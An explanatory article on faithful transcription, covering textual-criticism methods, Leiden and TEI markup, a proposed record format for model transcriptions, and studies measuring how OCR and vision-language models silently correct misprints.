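When two copies of a lost text disagree, critics often prefer the harder reading, meaning the one a copyist would have found stranger. Copyists tend to replace unusual words with familiar ones and seldom do the reverse.

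Copyists also correct facts. The Gospel of Mark opens with a quotation that early manuscripts attribute to Isaiah, although its first part comes mainly from Malachi. Most later manuscripts have "in the prophets" instead, which removes the mistake. Modern editors generally print "Isaiah", because a copyist is more likely to have corrected the error than to have introduced it.

The formula from the first section shows why this can work even if the odd word is improbable in itself. The numbers here are invented. Two clerks copy the same lost page independently. One writes a rare word and the other a common word, which writers use 50 times as often in that phrase. A clerk turns the rare word into the common one 5% of the time and makes the opposite change 0.01% of the time. The probability of this disagreement is then

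- if the page had the rare word: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475
- if the page had the common word: 0.9999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001

The first figure is about 475 times the second. That outweighs the prior odds of 50 to 1 against the rare word and leaves odds of about 9.5 to 1 in its favour.

The result depends heavily on how easily clerks could have written the odd reading by mistake. If they turned the common word into the odd one 1% of the time, the odds would be about 10 to 1 in favour of the common word. Critics therefore want a harder reading to make sense on closer study. "Tbeme" is stranger than "theme", but a clerk could easily have written it by mistake.

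Like copyists, models often replace a word with a more common one, as with "them" for "theme". If two transcriptions of a scan disagree, and one has an unusual but meaningful word where the other has a common one, the unusual word is more likely to be the one on the page. Critics need this preference because the original is gone, but someone checking a model can usually look at the page. The calculation assumes that the two copyists worked independently, but two models that learned from much the same text may make the same replacement. Their agreement on the common word would therefore be weak evidence that the page has it.

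Human copyists and models also differ in which phrases are familiar to them. A seventeenth-century clerk would have found "babbled of green fields" odd, but nearly all modern editions of *Henry V* print it, so it probably appears far more often in a model's training data than the Folio's version. That familiarity might lead a model to write "babbled" when transcribing the Folio page.

### If every transcription involves interpretation

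Editors accept that a purely literal text doesn't exist, and one could object that it therefore makes no sense to demand one from a model. In *Transcribing the Source Text*, Kline and Perdue write that any typed version of a manuscript silently contains dozens of judgements. Menota's *Levels of text representation*, a chapter of a handbook for encoding medieval Nordic manuscripts, says that even the most exact kind of transcription involves interpretation, though less than a normalised text does.

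Sometimes an editor has no neutral way to print a text. Driscoll gives the example of Old Norse manuscripts in which scribes wrote a small capital to show a doubled consonant. Printing an ordinary capital gives a false impression of how the scribe used capitals, but printing two lowercase letters arguably normalises the text too much.

Even so, not every change is equal. A transcriber who reads a cramped loop as an "a" and not an "o" is judging what is on the page, and anyone else who knows the handwriting can look at the loop and disagree. Looking at the page can't settle whether to change "Catts" to "Ratts", because everyone agrees that the page has "Catts". Driscoll accepts that transcribers make many choices, but still thinks that no distinction in textual scholarship is more fundamental than the one between "what is physically present in the source and what is not".

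The objection does show that "literal" is an incomplete description. Two transcribers can copy the letter about the corn faithfully and produce different texts, because one keeps the line breaks and the other doesn't. A reader can't tell what a transcription leaves out unless the transcriber has stated the policy.

### What a written policy contains

A usable policy covers four things. These rules would suit the letter about the corn and others like it.

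| Part of the policy | Example |
|---|---|
| Kept | Spelling, capitals, punctuation and repeated words |
| Changed silently, by rule | Line breaks become spaces, and the date always goes at the top |
| Changed with a mark | Expanded abbreviations, and letters supplied where the paper is torn |
| Left alone | Apparent mistakes of sense or fact, such as "Catts" or a wrong date, which may go in a separate note |

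The silent changes need the most care. "Replace every '&' with 'and'" is a good silent rule because a reader who knows it has only one kind of change to allow for, that any "and" may have been an "&" in the source. "Correct obvious errors" is a bad rule because she can't know which words the transcriber found obviously wrong, so any word in the text might be a replacement.

Abbreviations show why editors need to mark some changes. Kline and Perdue use a letter Kline wrote in 1982 as their sample document. It mentions "D.C.", which could have meant either Don Cook or David Chesnutt, two scholars connected with the meeting she was arranging. Their edited version expands "D.C." in brackets but leaves other people's initials alone. If a model silently expanded every abbreviation, it would have to pick one of the two men, and the reader wouldn't know there had been a choice.

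A single policy may not suit a whole collection. Kline and Perdue advise editors to choose the method that works for most of the material and to explain any exception in a note. A language model could do the same with a batch of scans that are mostly typed forms with a few handwritten statements.

Editors also separate copying from correcting. In *Transcribing the Source Text*, Kline and Perdue recommend making the first transcription as literal as possible, even if the published text will be heavily corrected, because otherwise nobody can give a clear record of what changed. Senior editors should decide on corrections, not the junior staff who type the transcription. The typists should also turn off AutoCorrect, but a language model has no comparable setting to turn off its bias toward likely wording.

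Kline and Perdue want editors to give transcribers clear written instructions on which forms to expand and which misspellings to correct. An editor who has no time to write them should ask transcribers to type what they see. That is also a sensible default for a model, including when a written policy doesn't cover a case.

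## Marking corrections, restorations and doubtful readings

A written policy describes the kinds of change readers can expect in a transcription, and marks show where the transcriber made them. The most precise marks come from scholars of ancient inscriptions and papyri. They work from broken stones and torn sheets, so they constantly have to print what survives next to what they think is missing.

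### The Leiden Conventions

These scholars once used brackets in conflicting ways. At a 1931 meeting at the University of Leiden, they agreed on a common system, the Leiden Conventions, which editors still use with small variations.

Suppose the letter about the corn were in worse condition. A tear has removed the end of "Corn", damp has blurred the start of "Hall", and the clerk has left out the word "from". An editor who follows the conventions could print it like this:

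> I rec(eive)d y(ou)r Letter & have sent ye Co[rn] by Capt(ain) Ḥạll. Pray keep it dry and {and} safe ⟨from⟩ ye Catts.

| Mark | Example | What the editor is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Dot under a letter | Ḥạll | Traces survive that fit this letter, but they could fit others, and the editor needed the context to choose |
| Square brackets | Co[rn] | These letters were once on the page and are now gone; the editor has restored them |
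| Dots in square brackets | Co[··] | Two letters are gone, and the editor offers no restoration |
| Dashes in square brackets | Co[- - -] | An unknown number of letters is gone |
| Dots without brackets | Co·· | Two letters have left traces that the editor can't read |
| Round brackets | Capt(ain) | The writer abbreviated the word, and the editor has filled it out |
| Angle brackets | ⟨from⟩ | The writer left this out by mistake, so it was never on the page |
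| Braces | {and} | This is on the page, but the writer put it there by mistake |

Square and angle brackets both enclose words missing from the page. The choice of bracket shows whether those words were ever there, which matters to anyone studying how carefully the clerk worked.

A reader can undo all of these marks by deleting the text in square, round or angle brackets and keeping the text in braces. This leaves "I recd yr Letter & have sent ye Co by Capt Hall. Pray keep it dry and and safe ye Catts." Those are the surviving letters, including two doubtful ones in "Hall".

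Readers can interpret these marks only if they know which system the editor used. In ordinary English prose, square brackets enclose anything an editor adds, so "[from]" could be a word lost from the document, a word its writer forgot or the editor's explanation. *Guidelines for editing papyri*, from the international association of papyrologists (AIP), calls the Leiden system "a rather minimalist platform" that even specialist editors apply differently. A model that uses these marks should therefore include a key.

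The 1931 system also has no mark for changing a legible word, such as "Catts" to "Ratts", so such corrections go in the notes. The epigraphers Hans Krummrey and Silvio Panciera later expanded the system. Their additions, listed in Eastern Necropolis of Concordia's *Krummrey-Panciera & EpiDoc Encoding*, include half-brackets around letters that an editor has corrected. An editor would print ⸢Ratts⸣ and give the clerk's "Catts" in a note. A reader who has only the printed line can then see that the editor changed the word, but not what the clerk wrote.

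### Sic, the dagger and the apparatus

*Sic*, Latin for "thus", follows a reading that looks like a copying mistake but isn't one. In "Enable theme [sic] to provide", it shows that the misprint is in the source. The Women Writers Project's *Errors in the original* recommends it for readings so odd that readers might blame the transcriber, even if nobody can suggest a correction. The same guidance urges caution with older texts, whose spelling varied, so "Catts" in an eighteenth-century letter does not deserve a *sic*, though "recieve" in a modern report might.

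Editors put daggers around a passage they judge corrupt but can't repair. An editor of *Henry V* who trusts neither the Folio nor Theobald's conjecture could print "and †a Table of greene fields†". Like *sic*, daggers mean that the editor vouches for the copying, but they also mean that the editor believes the author can't have written the passage and that no proposed repair is good enough.

The critical apparatus is a set of notes, usually at the foot of the page, that records the readings an editor rejected and where they came from. TEI's *Representation of Primary Sources* has an example from Chaucer's Wife of Bath, who asks why so wise a being made the sexual organs. In the Hengwrt manuscript the being is a "wight", or creature. The scholar E. Talbot Donaldson proposed "wright", meaning maker, on the strength of a Latin source and three late manuscripts that are usually unreliable. A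 Cambridge manuscript has "wyf". An apparatus entry can fit all this into one line:

> wight *Hengwrt*; wright *three late manuscripts, Donaldson*; wyf *Cambridge Gg.1.27*

The note lets a reader see that "wright" in the main text has little support and choose another reading. Without the note, "wright" would look like Chaucer's undisputed word.

### One file, two texts

The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) maintains a widely used standard for encoding texts. Its tags make the same distinctions as the printed marks, but in a form that software can process. The person encoding the text records competing versions of a word side by side, and a small program called a stylesheet controls which is displayed.

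| TEI tag | What the encoder records | Literal view | Corrected view |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sic` with `corr` | An apparent error and its correction | The error | The correction |
| `orig` with `reg` | An old or unusual spelling and the regular one | The original spelling | The regular spelling |
| `surplus` | Letters the writer added by mistake | Keeps them | Drops them |
| `unclear` | Letters read without full confidence | Shows them as doubtful | Shows them as doubtful |
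| `supplied` | Text that the editor provides | Leaves it out, with a gap if text was lost | Shows it in brackets |
| `gap` | A place where the encoder transcribes nothing | Shows the gap | Shows the gap |

The end of the letter about the corn could look like this in a TEI file:

```xml
dry and <surplus>and</surplus> safe from ye
<choice>
  <sic>Catts</sic>
  <corr resp="#editor" cert="low">Ratts</corr>
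</choice>
```

From the same file, one stylesheet can print "dry and and safe from ye Catts" and another "dry and safe from ye Ratts". EpiDoc's *Appendix* (2025), part of the guidelines for using TEI on inscriptions and papyri, confirms that a single encoded edition can produce both kinds of view. This works only if the encoder recorded both words. TEI also permits `corr` alone, for projects that mainly want a readable text, which leaves no record of "Catts" in the file. A model producing a literal text should never use `corr` that way.

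Extra labels, called attributes, record the details. In the example, `cert` gives the editor's confidence as high, medium or low, and `resp` identifies who proposed the correction. A `source` attribute can name the manuscript a reading came from. As TEI's *Supplied text* explains, a `reason` attribute on `supplied` distinguishes lost text from text the scribe forgot, as square and angle brackets do.

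The `hand` attribute identifies whose writing is on the page, so readers can tell a writer's changes from an editor's. William James added "But" to the start of a sentence that began "One must have lived longer", and forgot to lowercase the "O". The TEI version records "But" as James's addition and the lowercase "o" as the work of his editor, Fredson Bowers. A model transcribing a draft should likewise treat the writer's own deletions and insertions as part of the document.

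The choice of tag can matter even if every version shows the same letters. On a rubbed leaf of the *Elder Edda*, a medieval Icelandic manuscript, the last three letters of the word "daga" are damaged. In an example from TEI, one transcriber could mark them as damaged but readable, another as `unclear` and a third as `supplied`. All three versions print "daga", but the first transcriber claims to have read the whole word, the second doubts the ending, and the third read only the "d".

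An honest report of a doubtful reading sometimes has to list several possibilities. EpiDoc's *Ambiguous Characters with Alternatives Offered* (2025) describes a Greek inscription that breaks off after a damaged letter. The editor, Joyce Reynolds, noted that the remains fit any of seven letters, and the encoded version gives all seven. A dot under one of them would have marked it as doubtful without showing the alternatives.

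### An output format for a model

A model doesn't need to write TEI to keep these distinctions. It can return a literal transcription, followed by one record for each place where it has a doubt or a suggestion. Each record needs a line number, so that the reader can find the place, and five fields:

- The *literal reading* contains only what is on the page, or a gap of stated length.
- The *proposed reading* is what the model thinks the writer meant, or what it thinks once filled the gap. It can stay empty if the model has no good suggestion, which is the equivalent of the dagger.
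- The *kind of change* uses a short fixed list, such as doubtful letters, lost text, omitted text, expanded abbreviation, regularised spelling, corrected error and questionable fact.
- The *grounds* are the evidence for the proposal.
- The *confidence* has two parts, one for the literal reading and one for the proposal.

The confidence needs two parts because a model can be certain that the page has "theme" and almost certain that the writer meant "them". A single figure of 95% wouldn't show which one it described. TEI also separates the two, since its `cert` attribute applies to the reading of the letters when used on `unclear` and to the correction when used on `corr`.

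The grounds for a reading should also show whether the evidence is the marks on the page or the meaning of the passage. TEI's *Certainty, Precision, and Responsibility* gives an example in which an encoder assigns the reading "gun" a certainty of 0.8 because "a gun makes more sense in a holdup". That is good evidence that the writer meant "gun", but weaker evidence that the letters on the page spell it.

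People already use simpler formats. *The Digital Paleographer* describes a Gemini prompt that asks for "[?]" at uncertain readings and "[illegible]" at unreadable ones. A second pass then produces a commentary on how the model read the page. This is easy to set up, but a question mark doesn't show which letters are in doubt or what the alternatives are. In *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition*, Cohen (2025) describes a more useful response, in which Gemini transcribed an 1850 letter by the mathematician George Boole, then listed places where it might be wrong and gave alternative readings.

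### The sugar loaf

In October 2025 the historian Mark Humphries gave an unreleased Gemini model a photograph of a page from a merchant's daybook, kept in Albany in 1758. He describes the result in Generative History's *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?*. His prompt told the model to transcribe the text "exactly as it appears on the page". One line records the sale of a sugar loaf, the hard cone in which merchants then sold sugar:

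> To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1

For "145", the model wrote "14 lb 5 oz".

The price, "1/4", is 1 shilling and 4 pence, or 16 pence. The last three numbers are the total in pounds, shillings and pence. A shilling is 12 pence, so 19s 1d is 229 pence. A pound in weight has 16 ounces, so sugar at 16 pence a pound cost a penny an ounce, and 229 pence bought 229 ounces, which is exactly 14 lb 5 oz. If the clerk had meant 145 lb, the sugar would have cost £9 13s 4d.

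The inference was very good and astonished Humphries, but he still counts the result as a transcription error because the clerk didn't write "14 lb 5 oz". A tiny mark above the 1 may stand for pounds, but a literal reading would give "1 lb 45" or "145 lb".

The literal reading isn't entirely settled either. In Generative History's *The Sugar Loaf Test*, written when Google released Gemini 3 the following month, Humphries prints the weight as "14 5" and calls the space "somewhat ambiguous". Given the original prompt, the released model also almost always wrote "14 5". In its visible reasoning, it often identified this as 14 lb 5 oz and mentioned checking it against the total. This correctly keeps the inference out of the transcription, but someone who receives only the transcription never sees it.

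The output format would keep both. The table shows the sugar and two other entries from the same page.

| Literal reading | Proposed reading | Kind of change | Grounds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145, or 14 5 | 14 lb 5 oz | Omitted units | Merchants sold loaf sugar by weight, and this weight gives the exact total | Digits high, spacing low; proposal high |
| @2/ | @2/0 | Regularised form | "2/" means 2 shillings and no pence | Reading high; proposal high |
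| ½ gallon of cordial, no unit price | 5s 6d a gallon | Omitted text | The half gallon cost 2s 9d | Reading high; proposal medium |

In the first test, the model changed "@2/", the price of a punch bowl, to "@2/0" without marking the change. This does little harm to anyone adding up the page, but it removes a little evidence of how the clerk kept his books. The price of the cordial gets only medium confidence because it depends on the assumption that the merchant charged for a half gallon at the full gallon's rate.

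The cordial entry comes from a later test, in which Humphries asked for interpretations in square brackets. Gemini 3 gave the right weight for the sugar in all 20 attempts and put the missing cordial price in brackets as 5/6. Under the Leiden Conventions, those brackets would wrongly mean that the clerk had written a price that was later lost to damage. The model also wrote "Cordeals [Cordials]", although Humphries quotes the page as "Cordeal". If his quotation is exact, the model marked the modern spelling as its own but not the "s" it had added.

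Keeping the inference out of the transcription matters most when the clerk has made a mistake. Suppose he had written 14 7 and still charged 19s 1d. A model that works out weights from totals might transcribe that as 14 lb 5 oz too. Every line would then balance, and a historian studying how often the merchant overcharged or undercharged his customers would find no errors.

### Ranked restorations of ancient inscriptions

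A gap in an inscription often has several plausible restorations. Google DeepMind and its academic partners have built two systems that propose them, Ithaca for ancient Greek inscriptions (2022) and Aeneas for Latin ones (2025). Both give the historian a ranked list of restorations with a probability for each, instead of a single completed text. Aeneas can also propose restorations when nobody knows how many letters are missing, and it retrieves similar inscriptions for comparison.

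A ranked list of restorations is like a critical apparatus for which no editor has yet chosen a reading. The list is useful because the first candidate is often wrong. In tests that Ithaca's developers published in 2022, the system alone was right 62% of the time, historians alone 25%, and historians using Ithaca 72%. The developers could score the answers because they had hidden letters they already knew. In a real gap, nobody knows the missing letters, and the right restoration may not be on the list.

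Google DeepMind has since connected both systems to Gemini, so that historians can ask for restorations in ordinary language. A chat reply can easily reduce a ranked list to its first entry. A historian who wants to publish a restoration should ask for the whole list, with the probabilities and parallels, and record who or what proposed the restoration she prints.

### What marks cost

Marks make a text harder to read. The damaged letter about the corn has seven marked places in two short sentences, and a page marked that heavily is tiring even for specialists. Some screen readers read out every bracket, while others may skip them, depending on the settings. A clean text with separate records avoids most of the clutter, but people may never open the records.

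Marks also disappear when people copy text. Dots under letters are especially likely to be lost, because some software drops them or can't display them. Search indexes often ignore brackets. If "Co[rn]" loses its brackets, the editor's restoration looks like part of the original text. If a future model trains on that copy, it will learn the guess as part of the source.

The safest arrangement therefore does little damage when the marks are lost. If the main text has the clerk's "Catts" and the note has the editor's guess, "Ratts", someone who copies only the main text still has the clerk's word. Putting "Ratts" in the main text would leave that person with only the guess. Where text is lost, the main text should have words such as "[two letters missing]" instead of a restoration, so that the gap survives copying.

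Confidence scores can give a false sense of precision. TEI shows Donaldson's "wright" with a certainty of "medium", then with a certainty of 0.7, and describes the two as equivalent, although nobody measured the 0.7. A model's score is no better unless someone has checked that about nine in ten of the proposals it scores at 0.9 are right. In the earlier example of a quoted contract, a silent correction needed to be more than 98% likely to be right, so a model that scores its corrections at 99% but gets only 95% of them right would make silent corrections when it should have left the text alone. Three levels with stated meanings, such as "low: don't use this without looking at the page", are easier to interpret.

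The reasons a model gives for a reading can mislead in the same way. When Humphries tried the bracketed format on GPT-5.1, it read the sugar as 15¼ lb at 1s 3d a pound and gave the price and the total as its basis for the weight. Generative History points out that these figures don't quite produce the total. They fall only a quarter of a penny short, though, which a merchant might have rounded up. The model had misread the price, so the weight it calculated was also wrong, even though the figures almost matched the total. The output flagged the weight as hard to read but gave no warning about the price.

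Finally, a model can mark too much. In a discussion on Generative History, Humphries reports that a Gemini transcription of his test documents contained 139 errors. He flagged words by comparing it with transcriptions from two other models. A reader who checked about 350 flagged words would find 106 of the errors. Adding a fourth model would catch 15 more, but the reader would have to check about 800 words in total. The reader would make roughly three checks per error found in the first round and thirty in the extra round. Humphries decided that the extra round wasn't worth it because the remaining errors were mostly modernised spellings and abbreviations, though thirty checks per error might be reasonable for a list of drug doses.

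Some models do the opposite and ignore instructions to mark unreadable text, which a later section covers. A model that marks too much can group its marks, as editors do. TEI allows one note to serve many corrections. In a manuscript of the medieval historian Dudo of Saint-Quentin, a scribe wrote "mens" for "iners" and "negata" for "uegetata", each time replacing a word with a more familiar one that looks similar, and a single note explains both. A model that finds the same odd spelling forty times can likewise make one record listing all forty lines, and keep separate records for the names, numbers and doubtful words that a reader needs to check one at a time.

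## Transcribing a legible page: how often models rewrite it and what an instruction changes

Notes about doubtful readings and suspected errors help only if the transcription is literal. If a model has already changed "theme" to "them", the text no longer contains the error for it to mark. Such changes are easiest to study in sharp print, because anyone can look at the page and see what the model should have written.

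### The FaithC4 test

Lee and colleagues built a test called FaithC4 from 1,455 passages of web text, 500 each in English and Chinese and 455 in Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters in each passage, set it in small but clear type on a single page and gave the pages to 15 systems. A system gets an altered word right only if it copies the altered spelling. They used three kinds of alteration:

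- Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd".
- Similar letters replace the originals with others of much the same shape, which gives "stsndord".
- Random letters replace the whole word, which gives "xkpmewqi".

Lee and colleagues scrambled about 44 of the roughly 600 words on an English page, leaving numbers and very short words alone. They didn't scramble the Chinese pages because Chinese has no spaces between words. They told the general-purpose models only to extract all the text, without mentioning errors, so the results show what those models do by default.

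The table shows the added word error for ten of the systems on the English pages. Added word error is the rise in a system's word error rate, in percentage points, over its rate on unaltered pages. The OCR-specialised systems are vision-language models trained mainly to extract text from documents.

| System | Type | Scrambled | Similar letters | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Traditional | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
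| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | OCR-specialised | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised | 3.42 | 2.48 | 0.76 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 1.94 | 1.98 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 2.29 | 1.95 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 3.31 | 3.04 | 1.33 |
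| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 6.90 | 6.77 | 3.21 |

The alterations added at most 0.72 points for traditional OCR, between 0.10 and 3.42 for the OCR-specialised models, and up to 6.90 for the general models. Lee and colleagues attribute this order to the strength of each system's language prior.

A system's own score is a better guide to how much it rewrites than its type is. Gemini-3-Flash is a general-purpose model, but the alterations added at most 0.23 points to its error, about as little as for traditional OCR, so a general model doesn't have to rewrite what it transcribes. olmOCR was built for documents, but scrambled words added more errors to its output than to that of six of the eight general models.

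The figures from Lee and colleagues only loosely support their claim that the same order holds in all three languages. On Korean pages, random letters raised Tesseract's error by 3.59 points, more than any other system's, and Tesseract already got 40% of the words wrong on unaltered Korean pages. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B made slightly fewer errors on altered pages than on clean ones. Traditional OCR is a sensible choice for a literal copy of English print, but these results don't support using it for Korean.

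A larger model isn't a reliable fix either. Lee and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. Word error on clean English pages fell from 0.39% in the smallest to 0.17% in the largest. But scrambling added the least error in the 2-billion version, at 0.97 percentage points, and about 1.5 points in each of the three largest.

### How many altered words the models rewrote

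Word error includes every kind of mistake, so Lee and colleagues also sorted each system's errors on scrambled English words. They classed an error as "rewritten" if the system restored the original word. The other three classes cover near misses, looser resemblances and unrelated words. They report that Qwen3.5-4B rewrites 27% of altered words and olmOCR rewrites 59%.

Those percentages are shares of the errors. The four classes add up to 100%, and none of them covers words the system copied correctly, which were the great majority. Other figures in the same study let us estimate the true rates. Qwen3.5-4B got 3.0% of scrambled words wrong, so if 27% of those errors were rewrites, it rewrote about 0.8% of the scrambled words. The same calculation gives 2.8% for olmOCR and 4.8% for InternVL3.5-4B, the highest of the 15. At 44 scrambled words per page, Qwen3.5-4B would rewrite about one every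 three pages and olmOCR a little more than one per page.

These lower figures are still a problem for anyone who needs a literal copy, because a restored word looks right. They also leave out some plausible substitutions. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, DeepSeek-OCR restored "ayreadl" to "already" but turned "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected". Under Lee and colleagues' definition, "expected" would not count as rewritten, but it is as hard to spot as "already" and is also the wrong word.

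FaithC4 doesn't test misprints like "theme" for "them" very well, because its alterations mostly produce non-words, whereas many real errors are valid words in the wrong place. A model might be more likely to copy "theme" because it is a real word, or less likely because the correction is so small. Karamolegkou and colleagues come a little closer to testing such errors in their work on Ancient Greek. They shuffle whole words in some versions of a page and the letters inside words in others, which separates expectations about word order from expectations about spelling.

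### Errors on words that nobody altered

The altered words also made some models worse at reading the rest of the page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean English pages, but 2.93% of the *unaltered* words wrong on pages with scrambled words. The same error rate rose from 0.42% to 3.76% for olmOCR, but only from 0.35% to 0.41% for Gemini-3-Flash.

Most of the errors are in unaltered words because there are far more of them than scrambled ones. On a typical page with 44 scrambled words and 555 unaltered ones, Qwen3-VL-4B would get about 2 of the scrambled words and 16 of the unaltered ones wrong. Roughly nine in ten of its errors would therefore be in unaltered words, and a proofreader who checked only the odd-looking words would miss most of the errors.

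The cause of this is unclear. Lee and colleagues suspect that rewriting and these wider errors share a mechanism, because models that do more of one tend to do more of the other. A string like "sdanartd" in the output may also make the model's later predictions less reliable. The published rates combine wrong words with missing ones, so they don't show whether the model misread single words or skipped whole lines.

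Some of the same models had trouble with real product codes. Lee and colleagues took 150 documents containing ten-character codes such as B0CNSR37BD and scored each system on how many codes it found and how many of its answers were right. The median score was 69% for models that read the pages directly and 94% for systems that transcribed the pages and gave the text to a second model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, far more capable than the small models that read the pages directly. But Qwen3-VL-4B's score of 35% is low enough to rule it out for copying identifiers.

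### What happens inside the model

Lee and colleagues also looked for where rewriting happens inside Qwen3-VL-4B. The model processes its input in 36 layers, each of which transforms the lists of numbers that represent the text and image. The researchers highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked the model which word it was. They tested the original word and each kind of altered version.

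They measured how much attention the model gave to the highlighted word, meaning the weight of that part of the image in the calculation of the first output token. They also measured how similar the model's internal representations of the original and altered versions of a page were, on a scale where 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

The model gave scrambled words more attention than the originals, about twice as much in an early layer and again near the end, though less in some middle layers. So it doesn't seem that the model rewrites words because it overlooks them. Its representations of the original and altered words were almost identical up to layer 12 and then diverged. In the last layer, similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for similar letters and 0.32 for random letters.

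The model restored the original word in 4.9% of the scrambled cases and 6.0% of those with similar letters, but never with random letters, which leave no recognisable word to restore. Nearly all the words it restored had kept a representation close to the original's. When Lee and colleagues split the scrambled cases into four equal groups by similarity, 19 of the 20 rewrites fell in the most similar group. The 4.66% they report for this group is its rewrites as a share of all the scrambled cases. Within the group, which had about 100 cases, the model rewrote nearly one word in five.

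Lee and colleagues conclude that similarity controls whether the model rewrites, but their experiment shows only that the two are correlated. They measured similarity just before the model produced its answer. If the model's answer is already fixed as "standard" in both cases by then, its last layer should look much the same in both, so the high similarity may be a result of the rewriting. To settle the question, someone would have to change the representation directly and see whether the answer changes.

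Some of the trouble may also start earlier, in the part of the model that converts the image into numbers. In *MonkeyOCRv2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained this part to reconstruct the page's pixels as well as to support transcription. At low resolution, the extra training nearly halved the gap in accuracy between ordinary and scrambled text. This suggests that, at least on blurry pages, models rely on context partly because they have lost details of the letters.

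In the highlighted-word test, the model restored 8–10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. This doesn't show that it would copy misprinted long words faithfully, because the pattern rests on only 20 rewritten words, and scrambling a long word usually moves many letters, while a typical misprint changes one or two. The task was also harder than ordinary transcription. The model copied only 69% of the scrambled words exactly, compared with about 96% on whole pages.

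### What a no-correction instruction changed

To see whether an instruction helps, Lee and colleagues repeated the English test on two models with the longer prompt described earlier, which warns of typos and scrambled words and tells the model not to fix them. The table shows the word error rate on clean pages and how many points each kind of alteration added.

| Model | Prompt | Clean pages | Scrambled | Similar letters | Random letters |
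|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Plain | 0.29% | +2.04 | +2.05 | +1.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | No correction | 0.66% | +1.07 | +1.33 | +1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Plain | 0.25% | +1.48 | +1.63 | +0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No correction | 0.34% | +1.04 | +1.10 | +0.50 |

The instruction cut the added error by between 30% and 48%, but it also increased errors on clean pages. For Qwen3-VL-4B, whether it reduces the total depends on how many pages contain altered words. On a page with scrambled words, total error falls from 2.33% (0.29 + 2.04) to 1.73% (0.66 + 1.07), a saving of 0.60 points. On a clean page it rises by 0.37 points. If f is the share of pages with scrambled words, the instruction lowers the overall word error only if

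f × 0.60 > (1 − f) × 0.37

This requires f to be above about 38%. Few real collections have that many pages in such bad condition, so on this measure alone most users would do better without the instruction.

That threshold is far from certain, and for Qwen3.5-4B it is about 20%. Lee and colleagues also tested the instruction with the models' reasoning mode switched on. Qwen3-VL-4B produced no reasoning, so this run nearly repeated the main test, yet its error on clean pages was 0.29%, the same as with the plain prompt. If that figure is right, the instruction adds no error on clean pages and is worth using on any collection. The error that scrambled words added under the plain prompt also differed from the 3.31 points in the main test, so differences of a few tenths of a point may not mean much.

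Word error also shouldn't be the only measure, because it counts obvious slips and silent corrections alike. The rise of 0.37 points on clean pages comes to about two extra wrong words per page, and the published figures don't show whether those are obvious slips or changed names. A lawyer might accept obvious slips to get a copy that keeps the contract's own mistakes, but she wouldn't accept changed names.

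A real page may also have only one misprint, and correcting it barely affects the word error rate, even if it is the one word the reader cares about. Counting how many of the known errors the transcription keeps is more useful. A later section discusses this measure, called the preservation rate.

### A 317-page report with real misprints

The DAISY Consortium tested an instruction on a document with accidental errors, the 317-page final report of the Canadian commission on the April 2020 shootings in Nova Scotia, which contains the phrase "enable theme to provide". It had Gemini Flash 3.5 convert the report and compared about 70,000 words of the result with the text stored in the PDF.

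The two differed in 3.34% of words, which would suggest a poor transcription. But most of the differences that the consortium traced were faults in the stored text. It had kept about 478 hyphens from the ends of lines, and it had the wrong case for V, I or X in about 175 places, including "COvID". The faults that the consortium itemises come to about 660, while 3.34% of 70,000 words is over 2,300, so its published breakdown is incomplete. It did check each suspected change by the model against the printed page, and only four turned out to be real:

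- "theme" became "them".
- "would came back" became "would come back".
- "Mi'kmag'ki", a name from the language of the Mi'kmaq people, became "Mi'kmaq'ki".
- The surname "Mae" became "Mac".

The last is an ordinary misreading, and the other three are silent corrections. The original prompt had detailed instructions for footnotes, tables and headings but none to copy the words exactly. The consortium then added its fidelity rule near the top of the prompt and ran the conversion five more times. One run had no deviations, and the other four had one or two each.

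The remaining changes varied from run to run. Two runs changed "came" to "come", one changed "provided" to "provide", and two altered the spelling of Mi'kmaq names. The consortium concludes that the rule made the model "safe on everything that matters", which is too generous if names matter. Still, an average of one deviation per run is a clear improvement on four. The comparison would be stronger if the consortium had also run the original prompt five times.

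Other models are similarly inconsistent. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, reports that Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept another, "permamentes".

The consortium compares nine tools, counting Gemini once for each prompt. Acrobat and MuPDF copy the stored text, including all its errors. The table shows the other seven.

| Tool | Type | Confirmed errors | Example |
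|---|---|---|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14 | Traditional OCR | 7, or 1 with French enabled | "Utøya" to "Utoya" |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | OCR-specialised model | 8–12 per run | "disserved" to "dissolved" |
| Gemini, original prompt | General model | 4 | "Mae" to "Mac" |
| Gemini, fidelity rule | General model | 0–2 per run | "came" to "come" |
| Marker | Several neural networks in sequence | 7 in every run, plus some misread letters | "denturist" to "dentist" |
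| Mistral OCR | Language-model service | Several in every run | "Portapique" to "Portuguese" |
| Equalify Reflow | Text extraction, then editing by Claude | About 260 changed quotation marks and at least one changed word per run | "firehall" to "firehouse" |

FineReader didn't change any wording. Its errors were lost or misread accents and other special letters, and most of them disappeared once the consortium set it to recognize French. The other tools' errors are harder to notice. A denturist makes and fits dentures and isn't a dentist, but a reader would have no reason to question "dentist" in a sentence about someone's job. Portapique is the community where the shootings began, so Mistral's "Portuguese" removes one of the most important names in the report.

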